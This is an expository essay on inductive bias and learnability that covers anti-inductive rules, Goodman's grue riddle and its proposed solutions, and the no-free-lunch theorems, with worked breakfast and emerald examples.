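# Inductive bias and learnability: can a learner systematically fail to generalise toward the truth?

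## What a learner is, and what it would mean for one to fail systematically

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of its data over others that fit the data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers write programs that use examples to make predictions about new cases, but people had inductive biases long before computers existed. Anyone who has eaten bread for years and expects the next loaf to nourish him has one. Learnability concerns which patterns a learner can find from examples, and under what conditions.

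A good bias helps a learner toward the truth. It is less obvious whether a bias could reliably lead a learner away from it, so that the learner does worse than chance on new cases. Philosophers were arguing about such "counter-inductive" methods in the 1950s. Computer scientists encountered them again in the 1990s, when theorems by David Wolpert seemed to show that standard learning methods were no better than their exact opposites.

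### The vocabulary, over breakfast

A *learner* is a rule that takes observed examples and returns predictions for cases not yet observed. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) treat it as a mathematical function. In their example, the learner predicts each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are seven possible records to predict from (one empty record on the first morning, two on the second, four on the third). A learner is therefore a list of seven predictions, one for each record, and there are 2⁷ = 128 such lists. All of them count as learners, including those that seem unreasonable. Human judgement that follows no fixed rule falls outside the definition.

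The *learning situation* is the true pattern together with the process that supplies the examples. In a second version of the breakfast, every bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not, any of which might be the true one. The kitchen determines which kinds are served. A *hypothesis class* is the set of patterns a learner may choose from, such as the six patterns that depend on a single feature ("hot bowls are tasty", "cold bowls are tasty", and so on). Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, so whoever picks the class supplies the bias.

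*Training error* is the share of training examples that the chosen pattern gets wrong, so one wrong prediction among six tasted bowls is a training error of 1/6. *Off-training-set error* is the share of wrong predictions on cases that were not in the training data. A learner that has tasted six of the eight kinds and mislabels one of the other two has an off-training-set error of 1/2. *Chance level* is the error of guessing without regard to the data, which is also 1/2 when there are two equally frequent labels.

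Under *i.i.d. sampling* ("independent and identically distributed"), every training and test example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose a kitchen rolls the same fair eight-sided die each morning to choose among eight kinds of bowl, and keeps doing so after training ends. Many test bowls will then be of a kind the learner has already tasted. If *f* is the pattern the learner has settled on and (*X*, *Y*) is a fresh bowl with its true label, the i.i.d. error is the probability that *f*(*X*) ≠ *Y*. The off-training-set error is the same probability given that the bowl is not among the training examples. A learner that memorises six kinds correctly and gets the other two wrong has an off-training-set error of 1, the maximum, but an i.i.d. error of only 2/8. Most of learning theory uses i.i.d. error. Wolpert preferred off-training-set error, which makes it easier to see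 when a learner goes wrong only on new examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think it is clearly better in general, because when labels are partly random, the learner still has something to estimate about familiar kinds of bowl.

### Why every learner needs a bias

David Hume gave the classic argument that observed cases do not by themselves support any conclusion about unobserved ones, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in the *Enquiry* (1748). As Henderson reconstructs it in *The Problem of Induction*, the step from "all bread so far has nourished" to "the next loaf will nourish" presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and we can argue for that only by pure reasoning or from experience. Pure reasoning fails because it can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and the course of nature could change tomorrow without contradiction.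 Arguing from experience that the resemblance has held so far assumes what it is supposed to prove. Hume accepted that people make the step anyway and attributed it to custom. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, stresses that the argument also applies to the most elaborate scientific inference, provided the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

Hume's problem is a design constraint for anyone building a learner. Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner without bias cannot go beyond its data. He defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances", a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden.

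Of the 256 possible labellings, four are consistent with the six bowls already tasted. These four cover every combination for the two untasted bowls, so each of those bowls is tasty in two labellings and not tasty in the other two. After the learner tastes a seventh bowl, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the eighth. A learner that relies on consistency alone therefore cannot predict whether a bowl is tasty until it has tasted it. Now suppose that the learner considers only the six one-feature patterns, and that the two hot bowls among the six were tasty and the four cold ones were not. Only "hot bowls are tasty" fits, so the learner predicts that both remaining bowls, which are hot, are tasty. The restriction makes this prediction possible, but it also causes a mistake if smell matters in hot bright bowls, and the learner could not have discovered this from the six bowls it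 tasted.

"Bias" is a neutral term here. A learner has to have a bias, and whether it leads toward the truth depends on the situation.

### Three rules and four outcomes

In a simpler version of the example, three learners see the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and predict whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1. The first, the repeater, always repeats the last symbol, so it predicts 1. The second, the coin-tosser, ignores the data and tosses a coin. The third, the reverser, always names the symbol that did not come last, so it predicts 0. The reverser is an *anti-inductive rule*, which predicts the opposite of the regularity it has observed.

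Salmon has a similar trio for estimating frequencies. A die has shown a two in one sixth of many throws. Induction by enumeration infers that the long-run frequency is one sixth. An "a priori rule" gives one sixth as well, but only because the die has six sides, and would have done so whatever the throws. The counterinductive rule infers five sixths. (That last rule needs some care. If all six sides have come up equally often, it assigns five sixths to each of them, and the six frequencies add up to 5. With two symbols the trouble disappears.)

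How the three rules fare depends on what sequence they meet. The table gives the long-run share of wrong predictions.

| Sequence | Repeater | Coin-tosser | Reverser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses of a coin that gives 1 in 80% of cases | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

(In the last row the repeater errs whenever two neighbouring tosses differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.)

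The repeater is *learning* on the first sequence because the data brings its error on new cases below chance. A rule that always answers 1 would also be perfect on that sequence, but not because of the data, and it would be wrong every time on 0, 0, 0, 0, where the repeater does well. One sequence is therefore not enough to distinguish learning from luck. The coin-tosser is *staying at chance*, as is every rule on the fair coin.

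*Wrong-pattern generalisation* means fitting the training data by a pattern that departs from the truth on some identifiable set of new cases. Suppose the kitchen serves only hot bright bowls, all tasty, and cold dull bowls, none of them tasty, and that heat is what makes the difference. A learner biased toward colour settles on "bright bowls are tasty". It has learned something, since this rule fits the training data without error and will keep predicting correctly as long as the kitchen serves only those two kinds of bowl. But it will be wrong about every hot dull bowl and every cold bright one.

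The reverser on a run of 1s has no such region. It is wrong about the next symbol, which comes from the same process as all the earlier ones. This is *systematic failure*, meaning predictions on unseen cases that are reliably worse than chance across a stated class of learning situations. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* between learning problems on which a learner generalises poorly and unusual test cases on which a trained model breaks down.

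Whether a learner fails systematically under that definition depends heavily on the stated class. If the class is all the kitchens where heat matters and colour merely went along with it in the training bowls, the learner that goes by colour fails systematically when tested only on bowls those kitchens never served. But any learner that is ever wrong fails systematically on some class, because we can collect its mistakes and call them a class. Systematic failure is therefore interesting only if the class can be described without mentioning the learner's mistakes, as in "sequences in which one symbol is more frequent than the other".

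A rule is anti-inductive because of what it predicts, but whether it fails depends on how its predictions turn out. The reverser's rule sounds perverse, yet on 0, 1, 0, 1, the second row of the table, it is never wrong, while the sensible-looking repeater is never right. Someone might object that the regularity in that sequence is the alternation, so a truly anti-inductive rule would predict a repeat. The objection is fair, and it means that "the opposite of the observed regularity" is undefined until somebody specifies which regularity counts, a difficulty that Nelson Goodman made famous with his invented colour word "grue".

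### When the environment reacts

A learner can also be wrong repeatedly, even without a perverse rule, because its predictions change what it is trying to predict. Markets are the standard example. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of a tenth head as (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 10/11. Yudkowsky writes that in finance, if everyone else also saw the nine heads, the chance is probably back to 50%. He also reports, without a source, that the Dow once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, but that the pattern disappeared after someone published it.

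The coin example is wrong if taken literally, as a reader signing as "behemoth" pointed out under the post, because traders' beliefs do not alter a coin. Trading moves the price of a bet on the coin. A contract that pays a dollar on heads should cost about 91 cents, and at that price a buyer gains nothing on average from knowing what everyone knows. Yudkowsky then added a postscript calling the coin a humorous exaggeration. Another reader noted that many market regularities survive publicity. Two shares of the same company keep nearly the same price, because nobody can make money by breaking the pattern. The slogan therefore holds only for regularities that traders can exploit, which tend to vanish when enough traders exploit them.

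One can tell a perverse learner from a reactive environment by swapping the learner and checking whether the sequence changes. If the repeater replaces the reverser on a run of 1s, the 1s continue and are now predicted correctly, so the fault was in the reverser's rule. In a market, the replacement rule also fails once enough people trade on it, because their trades remove the regularity it relies on. In the extreme case, an opponent reads each prediction and then supplies the other symbol. The repeater and the reverser are then both wrong every time, and their errors are no evidence of their biases. Systematic failure is therefore easier to identify when the pattern doesn't depend on what the learner predicts.

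### Three things the question could mean

Systematic failure could mean, first, failure in every possible situation. The opposite claim is sometimes made for ordinary induction, that it must work in all possible worlds. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, agreed with the philosopher Max Black in rejecting that claim, since there are possible worlds in which no method predicts anything. The reverser does not always fail either, because it succeeds on its alternating sequence. Whether every other learner also succeeds in some situation is a mathematical question, and the no-free-lunch theorems (results about a learner's error averaged over all possible situations) bear directly on it.

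A weaker demand is that the learner fail throughout some stated class of situations. Salmon has such a result for sequences in which the relative frequency of 1s approaches a limit. Someone who estimates the limit by the frequency observed so far will eventually come arbitrarily close to it, while a counter-inductive estimator will be consistently inaccurate unless the limit is one half. If the estimator swaps the two frequencies and the limit is *p*, its estimates approach 1 − *p*, so with *p* = 0.8 they approach 0.2 and the error approaches 0.6. The exception at one half fits the table, since repeating 0, 1 gives a sequence with that limit. The class of sequences on which the estimator fails can be described without mentioning the estimator. The result covers only the long run, however, and Salmon does not claim that the sequences people care about have limits.

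The third reading concerns the tasks that learners face in the actual world, so it needs evidence as well as proof. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of a range of real datasets. Most compressed to well below the size that random labels would need, which is strong evidence that those labels follow patterns with short descriptions. A learner biased against such patterns would presumably do badly on data like these. But these datasets have already been collected, and Hume said that no argument supports expecting the next one to resemble them. Anyone who judges whether a learner would fail in the actual world therefore relies on an inductive bias of their own.

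## Goodman's riddle: which pattern is the one to continue?

Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect an observed pattern to continue. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that the question assumes we know which pattern we have observed. Any record of observations fits many patterns, and they cannot all continue, because they imply different future observations. Goodman raised this problem in 1946 and gave it the form still discussed today in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he called it the new riddle of induction.

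### Grue and bleen

Goodman's example uses two invented colour words, *grue* and *bleen*. Let *t* be some future time, say the start of 2040. A thing is *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. *Bleen* is defined the same way, with green and blue swapped.

| | Somebody examines it before 2040 | Nobody examines it before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Green stone | grue | bleen |
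| Blue stone | bleen | grue |

An emerald that a jeweller examined last year and found to be green is also grue. It will still be both in 2050, since neither word requires a stone to change colour. (Some philosophers call a thing grue if it is green before *t* and blue afterwards, which does require a change. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that the core of the riddle stays the same either way.)

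The argument then goes as follows.

1. Finding that an A is B supports the generalisation "all As are B", whatever A and B may be.
2. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green.
3. Since *t* is still in the future, each of those emeralds is also grue.
4. So the same stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and support them equally.
5. The two generalisations conflict about any emerald that nobody examines before *t*. One implies that it is green and the other that it is blue.

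The second step reports an observation and the third follows from the definition, so the problem must be in the first. That step, usually called enumerative induction, is a rule about the form of an inference, and both inferences have that form. The same problem arises for properties other than colour. Every emerald examined so far is "examined before *t* and green, or not so examined and heavier than a tonne", so by the same rule the remaining emeralds should weigh more than a tonne. Goodman concluded that under this rule anything confirms anything.

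People knew before Goodman that patterns can break. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, recalls that in 1874 the economist and logician W. S. Jevons was collecting number patterns that hold for a while and then fail. (The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 41 × 41.) Goodman also accepted that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. He asked why we treat "all emeralds are green" as a reasonable conjecture and "all emeralds are grue" as a silly one when the evidence for them is the same. He called predicates like "green" *projectible* because their observed instances support applying them to new cases. The riddle is to say what makes a predicate projectible.

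### Grue mentions a date

Goodman pointed out that whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. This answers most people's first reply to the riddle, which is that grue is a trick word because its definition mentions a date, so we should restrict induction to predicates whose definitions don't. If a language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, its speakers can define "green" using a date, as applying to things examined before *t* if they are grue, and to all other things if they are bleen.

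Green and blue can be defined in terms of grue and bleen in exactly the same way as grue and bleen are defined in terms of green and blue. Let *c* be 1 for green and 0 for blue, and let *g* be 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. Then *g* = *c* for anything examined before *t*, and *g* = 1 − *c* for everything else. Solving for *c* gives *c* = *g* in the first case and *c* = 1 − *g* in the second, which are the same equations with the letters exchanged. Any rule that bans "grue" because of the form of its definition will therefore ban "green" when a grue-speaker applies it.

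Norton explains why it does not help to say that an early green stone and a late green stone really are the same colour, while an early grue stone and a late grue stone are not. A grue-speaker can define a word that works like our "same" but applies to the two grue stones and not to the two green ones.

Richard Swinburne proposed a different asymmetry, which is that we can tell a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell that it is grue. Where the two predicates lead to conflicting predictions, he proposed projecting the one that needs no date. Exchanging definitions does not remove this asymmetry, because it is a fact about what people can do. But it is not obvious why what people can see should bear on the colour of stones nobody has dug up yet, and most later replies face some version of this problem.

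### Track records and natural kinds

Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have often projected "green", meaning that they have used it to generalise from examined cases to new ones, but they have practically never projected "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman favours the one whose predicates have been projected more often. The record has to count how often people projected a predicate, and not just how often their predictions succeeded, because before *t* every successful prediction that something would be green would have been equally successful as a prediction that it would be grue.

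This fits his general view of justification. He thought that we justify rules of deduction by checking them against the deductions we accept, and he saw no reason to ask more of induction. One objection is that a community that had projected "grue" since the Stone Age would have "grue" as its entrenched predicate, so by Goodman's rule, it should expect blue emeralds. Goodman can accept this, because he never promised that the favoured prediction would come true. But entrenchment only describes a learner's bias, so we need something more to know whether the learner is heading toward the truth. Scorzato makes a related complaint that accounts that merely list the choices scientists have made are no use for judging a theory nobody has considered before.

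In his essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine connected projectibility with similarity. Green emeralds resemble one another and so form a kind, while a mixture of early green stones and late blue ones does not. Quine was uneasy because he could not define kinds without similarity, or similarity without kinds. One definition he discussed makes a kind a set whose members resemble one another more than any outsider resembles all of them. Goodman's counterexample was the set of all things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of the three traits, while every outsider has at most one and so shares none of them with some members. The set therefore meets the definition, though nobody would call it a kind.

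Quine thought that natural selection might explain why our sense of similarity works as well as it does, since animals that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. But all that selection took place before *t*, so an animal that sorted fruit by green and one that sorted it by grue would have eaten the same fruit. A defender of Quine could answer that sorting by grue requires keeping track of the date, and that an animal without that ability takes fewer resources to grow. That is plausible and may be why animals sort by green, but it doesn't show that later emeralds will be green.

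### Would it have been green anyway?

In 1975 Frank Jackson used a version of grue without the date, in which a thing is grue if it is either examined and green or unexamined and blue. He proposed adding a condition to enumerative induction. Before we extend a property from examined things to unexamined ones, we should ask whether the examined things would still have had it if nobody had examined them.

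Ordinary sampling needs some condition like this anyway. Someone who has only seen lobsters on a plate has only seen red ones, but cooking turned them red, so it would be a mistake to expect red lobsters in the sea. A green emerald that a jeweller has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it. But it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green emerald isn't grue. So only greenness meets the condition.

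The standard objection is that a believer in grue can say the reverse, that this emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Adina Roskies asks how Jackson knows what the emerald would have been like, and argues that any answer begs the question against the believer in grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that we know it from our general theory of the physical world, which we developed through long observation and explanation. He argues that using this theory to assess a newly invented predicate doesn't beg the question, unless we have to doubt everything we believe at once. He also thinks this symmetry differs from Goodman's. Everyone agrees that we can define "green" from "grue" and "bleen", but someone who thinks examining a stone affects its colour disagrees with us about how the world works.

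Christopher Dorst's version is more radical. Philosophers commonly hold that a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. A grue-speaker might count a world where the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar to ours than one where it is green. Warren answers that someone who used "similar" this way would not mean what we mean by it, or by "would", so the disagreement would be verbal. Warren seems right about the words, but if the grue-speaker also expects the next emerald to be blue, the two sides still disagree about what colour it will be.

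Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, rejects Jackson's use of the condition but employs a very similar one for a more modest purpose. He argues that accepting an observation as evidence that an emerald is green involves accepting that the emerald would have been green if nobody had observed it, while accepting the observation as evidence that the emerald is grue involves accepting that it would have been blue. Nobody can consistently accept both, so the same observation cannot confirm both generalisations, and "anything confirms anything" no longer follows. Schramm leaves open which of the two we should accept, and he allows that it can sometimes be the grue one. If a blue mineral turns green in light, for example, every sample anyone has looked at is green and the samples still in the rock are blue, so "grue" in Jackson's sense is the right predicate to project.

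Jackson's condition therefore works for people who already have a reliable account of what their observations depend on. But all the observations that support that account also fit a physics in which colours depend on dates. Warren would say that ordinary physics explains the observations better, and most people would first suggest that this is because it is simpler.

### Simplicity and the choice of primitives

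Goodman's symmetry is again a difficulty for any appeal to simplicity, because which claim is longer depends on the language. In English, "all emeralds are grue" is longer than "all emeralds are green" when spelled out, since "grue" has to be explained with a clause about the date. For a grue-speaker, "green" is the word that needs such a clause. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), alongside the theory of how many examples and how much computing a learner needs.

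Counting computing steps does not remove the problem. A program can translate from either vocabulary into the other by checking the date once per stone, so whatever a computer can do quickly with colours it can do almost as quickly with grue and bleen. The small difference that remains favours whichever words the programmer built in. (The length of the shortest program that outputs the data, known as Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of programming language in a similar way.)

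Scorzato generalises the trick. If a theory consists of two laws, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, we can define a new quantity Ξ = *a*² + *b*². Because squares are never negative, the law Ξ = 0 is true exactly when both of the old ones are. The same trick can compress any theory, however contrived, into one short equation. It also defeats attempts to count a theory's entities or *ad hoc* assumptions, because one symbol can stand for any number of them.

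### Scorzato's appeal to measurement

Scorzato responds that we have much less choice about what we can measure than about what to treat as logically basic. He builds on Peter Gärdenfors's 1990 proposal that natural properties form convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Scorzato requires convexity only of direct measurements, which should give a central value and a convex range of error. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 °C, but a single reading of "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1" makes no sense.

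Suppose that an instrument measures an emerald's colour within a second of *t*, and finds a wavelength between 520 and 540 nanometres, which is green. The clock is also slightly uncertain, so the reading might come from just before *t* or just after. Together the two uncertainties make a rectangle, which is convex. Now translate the reading into a grue scale that leaves wavelengths alone before *t* and afterwards replaces each wavelength *w* with 1000 − *w*, so that green and blue trade places. The earlier half of the rectangle stays at 520 to 540 and the later half moves to 460 to 480. The translated reading has two separate pieces with a gap between them, and so it cannot be the result of a direct measurement. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

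Scorzato addresses the objection that a different instrument might detect grue directly, with a convex range of error, by considering how anyone would build it. An instrument that measured colour and time internally and then converted the result would produce the split range. Widening the range to cover the gap would admit values that the measurement had excluded, and keeping only one piece would overstate the instrument's precision. An instrument that was as accurate as an ordinary one and still gave convex readings would need new physical laws and at least one new measurable quantity. It would also need the old quantities, because some objects remain green across *t* and the grue theory has to describe them too.

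Convexity alone does not settle which theories to prefer. Physicists rely on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and a silly rule with a long list of exceptions can use nothing but convex quantities. Scorzato therefore combines convexity with a measure of length. A theory has to include a list of the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and two formulations count as equivalent only if they agree in logic and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. (Replacing the standard metre with the length of your own foot keeps the logic of a theory but loses the precision, so it is not an equivalent formulation.) The complexity of a theory *M* is then the length of its assumptions *P* in its shortest equivalent formulation:

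*C*(*M*) = min { length of *P*(*M*′) : *M*′ equivalent to *M* }

We can no longer automatically prefer Ξ = 0, because in general we cannot measure Ξ directly and precisely enough. The grue theory is also longer than the green one, because it needs the extra quantity.

This is better than a bare appeal to simplicity, since it rests on an asymmetry that a grue-speaker cannot remove by redefining words. But it depends on physics. Scorzato rules out an accurate grue detector because current laws don't allow one, and we learned those laws by induction from observations made before *t*. He would not count this as a failure. On his view, a solution to Goodman's riddle should give a concise general rule that fits the choices scientists agree on, and demanding that the rule also make future success likely takes us back to Hume's problem. So if he is right, we know why scientists project "green", but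 not whether emeralds first observed after *t* will be green.

### A learner that sees grue

Section 1 described a repeater, which predicts that the last symbol will repeat, and a reverser, which predicts the other symbol. Suppose a repeater runs a sorting machine at an emerald mine where every stone is green. A camera examines one new stone a day and outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue. After the fourth day, at time *t*, a faulty software update swaps the two symbols. Over the whole sequence, 1 therefore means grue (examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue), and 0 means bleen.

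| Day | Stone | Camera's report | Repeater's prediction | Colour this implies | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | grue | none | none | |
| 2 | green | grue | grue | green | yes |
| 3 | green | grue | grue | green | yes |
| 4 | green | grue | grue | green | yes |
| 5 | green | bleen | grue | blue | no |
| 6 | green | bleen | bleen | green | yes |

On day 5, the learner has seen four grue stones and predicts that the fifth will also be grue, which is textbook induction. Described in colours, it has seen four green stones and predicts a blue one, which looks anti-inductive. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fifth stone is green, so the prediction is wrong in either vocabulary. Translating between the two vocabularies never changes whether a prediction is correct, because for any given stone it either leaves the labels for the prediction and the outcome alone or swaps both.

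How many mistakes the coding causes depends on the learner's rule. The repeater makes one mistake and recovers. A learner that predicts the more frequent symbol in its whole record, and has seen 1,000 stones before the update, will get the next 1,000 wrong, because grue remains the more frequent symbol until it has seen 1,000 bleen stones. No test before the update could distinguish either learner from one with a working camera, since until then the two cameras send identical reports.

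In a stranger vocabulary, the reverser can be described as a repeater. Let "A" mean green on odd-numbered days and blue on even-numbered days, and let "B" mean the opposite. If a stone is green on day 1, it is A. A learner that repeats the last letter predicts A for day 2, which means blue. If the stone on day 2 is green after all, it is B, and the learner predicts B for day 3, which again means blue. Its predictions always match the reverser's. Whether the rule is inductive or anti-inductive therefore depends on which words we use for the stones, but in either vocabulary it is wrong every time on a run of green stones.

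Norton argues that when two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, we have strong reason to think that they are the same facts in different notation. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes its values but doesn't affect how anything moves. In the same way, the repeater in As and Bs and the reverser in colours are one learner under two descriptions. The repeater with the faulty camera and a repeater with a working one are different learners, because they make different predictions about the stone on day 5, and a technician could find the fault. Norton thinks that facts of this kind usually distinguish green from grue, and that an account of induction can use them. Plain enumerative induction cannot, because it accepts any predicate. He argues that if somebody rewrote all of science in grue terms, "all emeralds are green"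 and "all emeralds are grue" would describe the same facts, or else differ in a way that nobody could express.

The choice of words still matters for deciding whether a learner fails systematically, because it affects which class a situation falls into. An endless run of green stones has one symbol more frequent than the other when described in colours, but when described in As and Bs it alternates and the two symbols are equally frequent. Someone could also invent a predicate that covers exactly the cases the learner gets wrong, and so describe that class without mentioning mistakes. We therefore have to either fix the vocabulary before looking at the learner's results, on independent grounds such as what the available instruments measure, or give every possible labelling of the cases equal weight. With equal weights, the vocabulary makes no difference, because changing it only shuffles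 the labellings.

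## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they show

Giving every possible labelling the same weight makes Goodman's invented words harmless, but it also makes a learner's observations useless for predicting new cases. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that, averaged over all possible situations, every learner makes the same share of mistakes on new cases. Wolpert published early versions in 1992, and Schaffer published another in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994). Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that computer scientists have ranked these results among the most important in the theory of learning, and that some philosophers have read them as a more radical version of Hume's argument.

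### Three mornings of oatmeal

Three mornings of oatmeal can turn out in eight ways, from TTT (tasty every day) to NNN (never tasty). The table shows how many wrong predictions three of the 128 possible learners make in each history. All three predict "tasty" on the first morning. After that, the repeater predicts the previous day's result, the reverser predicts the opposite of that result, and the optimist always predicts "tasty".

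| History | Repeater | Reverser | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same is true of all 128 learners. Each learner has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three histories, 2/3 in another three and 1 in the remaining one, so its average error is 1/2.

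To see why, we can take any learner and record whether each of its predictions was right or wrong. We can then work out the history from this score sheet. The learner makes its first prediction without any data, so if we know whether that prediction was right, we know what the first bowl was like. We then know what the learner predicted on the second morning, and can work out the second bowl in the same way, and then the third. Each of the eight possible score sheets therefore belongs to exactly one history. One sheet has no errors, three have one error, three have two and one has three. Over *n* mornings, the number of histories with exactly *k* errors is the number of ways to choose *k* mornings out of *n*, whatever the learner. Changing the learner can therefore change which histories it does well in, but not how many.

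A learner can also give probabilities instead of definite predictions. If we count a forecast of 70% "tasty" as an error of 0.3 when the bowl is tasty and 0.7 when it isn't, a cautious forecaster does very well or very badly in fewer histories, but its average error across all histories is still 1/2. The coin-tosser from section 1 is the extreme case, with an expected error of 1/2 in every history.

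### The theorem and its proof

The original theorem applies to the other version of the breakfast example, in which the learner tastes some kinds of bowl and predicts the rest. Suppose there are *m* kinds and the learner has tasted fewer than *m* of them. Averaged equally over all 2ᵐ ways of labelling the kinds, the learner's expected error on those it hasn't tasted (its off-training-set error) is exactly 1/2.

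To prove this, let *f* be the pattern that the learner settles on after seeing some training data, and let *x* be a kind of bowl that it has not tasted. The labellings that fit the data form pairs that differ only on *x*. Both labellings in a pair produce the same data, so the learner settles on the same *f*, which is right about *x* under one labelling and wrong under the other. So *f* is wrong about *x* in exactly half of the labellings that fit. The same is true for every untasted kind, so the average off-training-set error is 1/2 however often the kitchen serves each kind. This holds for any training data, so the average over the data is also 1/2.

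Four labellings fit the six tasted bowls in section 1. Whatever a learner predicts for the two remaining kinds, it gets both right under one of these labellings, only one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth. Schaffer calls this a conservation law, because a learner's good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

The theorem also covers kinds of bowl that are only sometimes tasty. Let *p* be the chance that a bowl of a given kind is tasty, and suppose that for each kind every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A prediction of "tasty" is then wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which again averages 1/2.

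The no-free-lunch result depends on scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) notes that some learners do better than others on average under other scoring rules, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose the outcomes 0 and 1 have equal weight. A learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. But the learner that answers 0.5 does better only because it hedges, and it would give the same answer whatever data it had seen.

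### Cross-validation and its opposite

*Cross-validation* is a standard way of choosing between learning methods. An engineer sets aside part of the data, runs each candidate method on the rest, and checks which best predicts the part set aside. She usually repeats this with different parts set aside, then runs the method that predicted best on all the data. *Anti-cross-validation* is the same procedure, except that she chooses the method that predicted worst.

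In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of favourite methods, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure takes in data and returns predictions, so each scientist is a learner by the definition in section 1. The theorem therefore implies that their average off-training-set errors are equal.

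For example, suppose the only candidates are "hot bowls are tasty" and "cold bowls are tasty". As in section 1, the two hot bowls tasted so far were tasty and the four cold ones were not. The first scientist chooses "hot bowls are tasty" and the second chooses "cold bowls are tasty". The two remaining kinds are both hot, so the first scientist predicts that both are tasty and the second predicts that neither is. If both are tasty, the first scientist gets both right and the second gets both wrong. If neither is tasty, the reverse is true. In the other two cases, each scientist gets one right. The second scientist's rule contradicts all six observations, but both scientists have an average error of 1/2 over the four cases.

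Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that, in general, anti-cross-validation has lower error than cross-validation in "as many" situations as the reverse. He put "as many" in quotation marks because the count weights each situation by the difference in error. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation is not an exception to the rule that no method is good everywhere, as many people had thought it was.

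Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He sees cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which we favour the theory that best predicts experiments done after it was proposed. He finds it odd that scientists argue about whether to prefer simple theories but not about whether to prefer theories that predict well, even though nobody has written down the assumption about the world that would justify the second preference. Two methods with the same average performance can still differ, because one can do much better in a few situations and slightly worse in many. Wolpert speculates that such differences might one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation.

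### What equal weights assume

Giving all 256 labellings the same weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each kind of bowl to decide whether it is tasty. If the first seven kinds turn out to be tasty, the chance that the eighth is tasty is still 1/2, because the coins are independent. All learners therefore do equally well on average at predicting the eighth. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted that the conservation law is true but objected that it matters only in a universe that is random in this way, where learning is impossible.

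Assigning equal weights is still an assumption, because the result depends on what is weighted equally. Suppose that every possible *number* of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, is equally likely, and that all labellings with the same number are equally likely. The labelling with eight tasty kinds has a weight of 1/9. There are eight labellings with exactly seven tasty kinds, so each has a weight of 1/72. After the first seven kinds turn out to be tasty, only two labellings remain, with weights of 1/9 and 1/72. The first seven bowls have therefore raised the chance that the eighth kind is tasty from 1/2 to 8/9.

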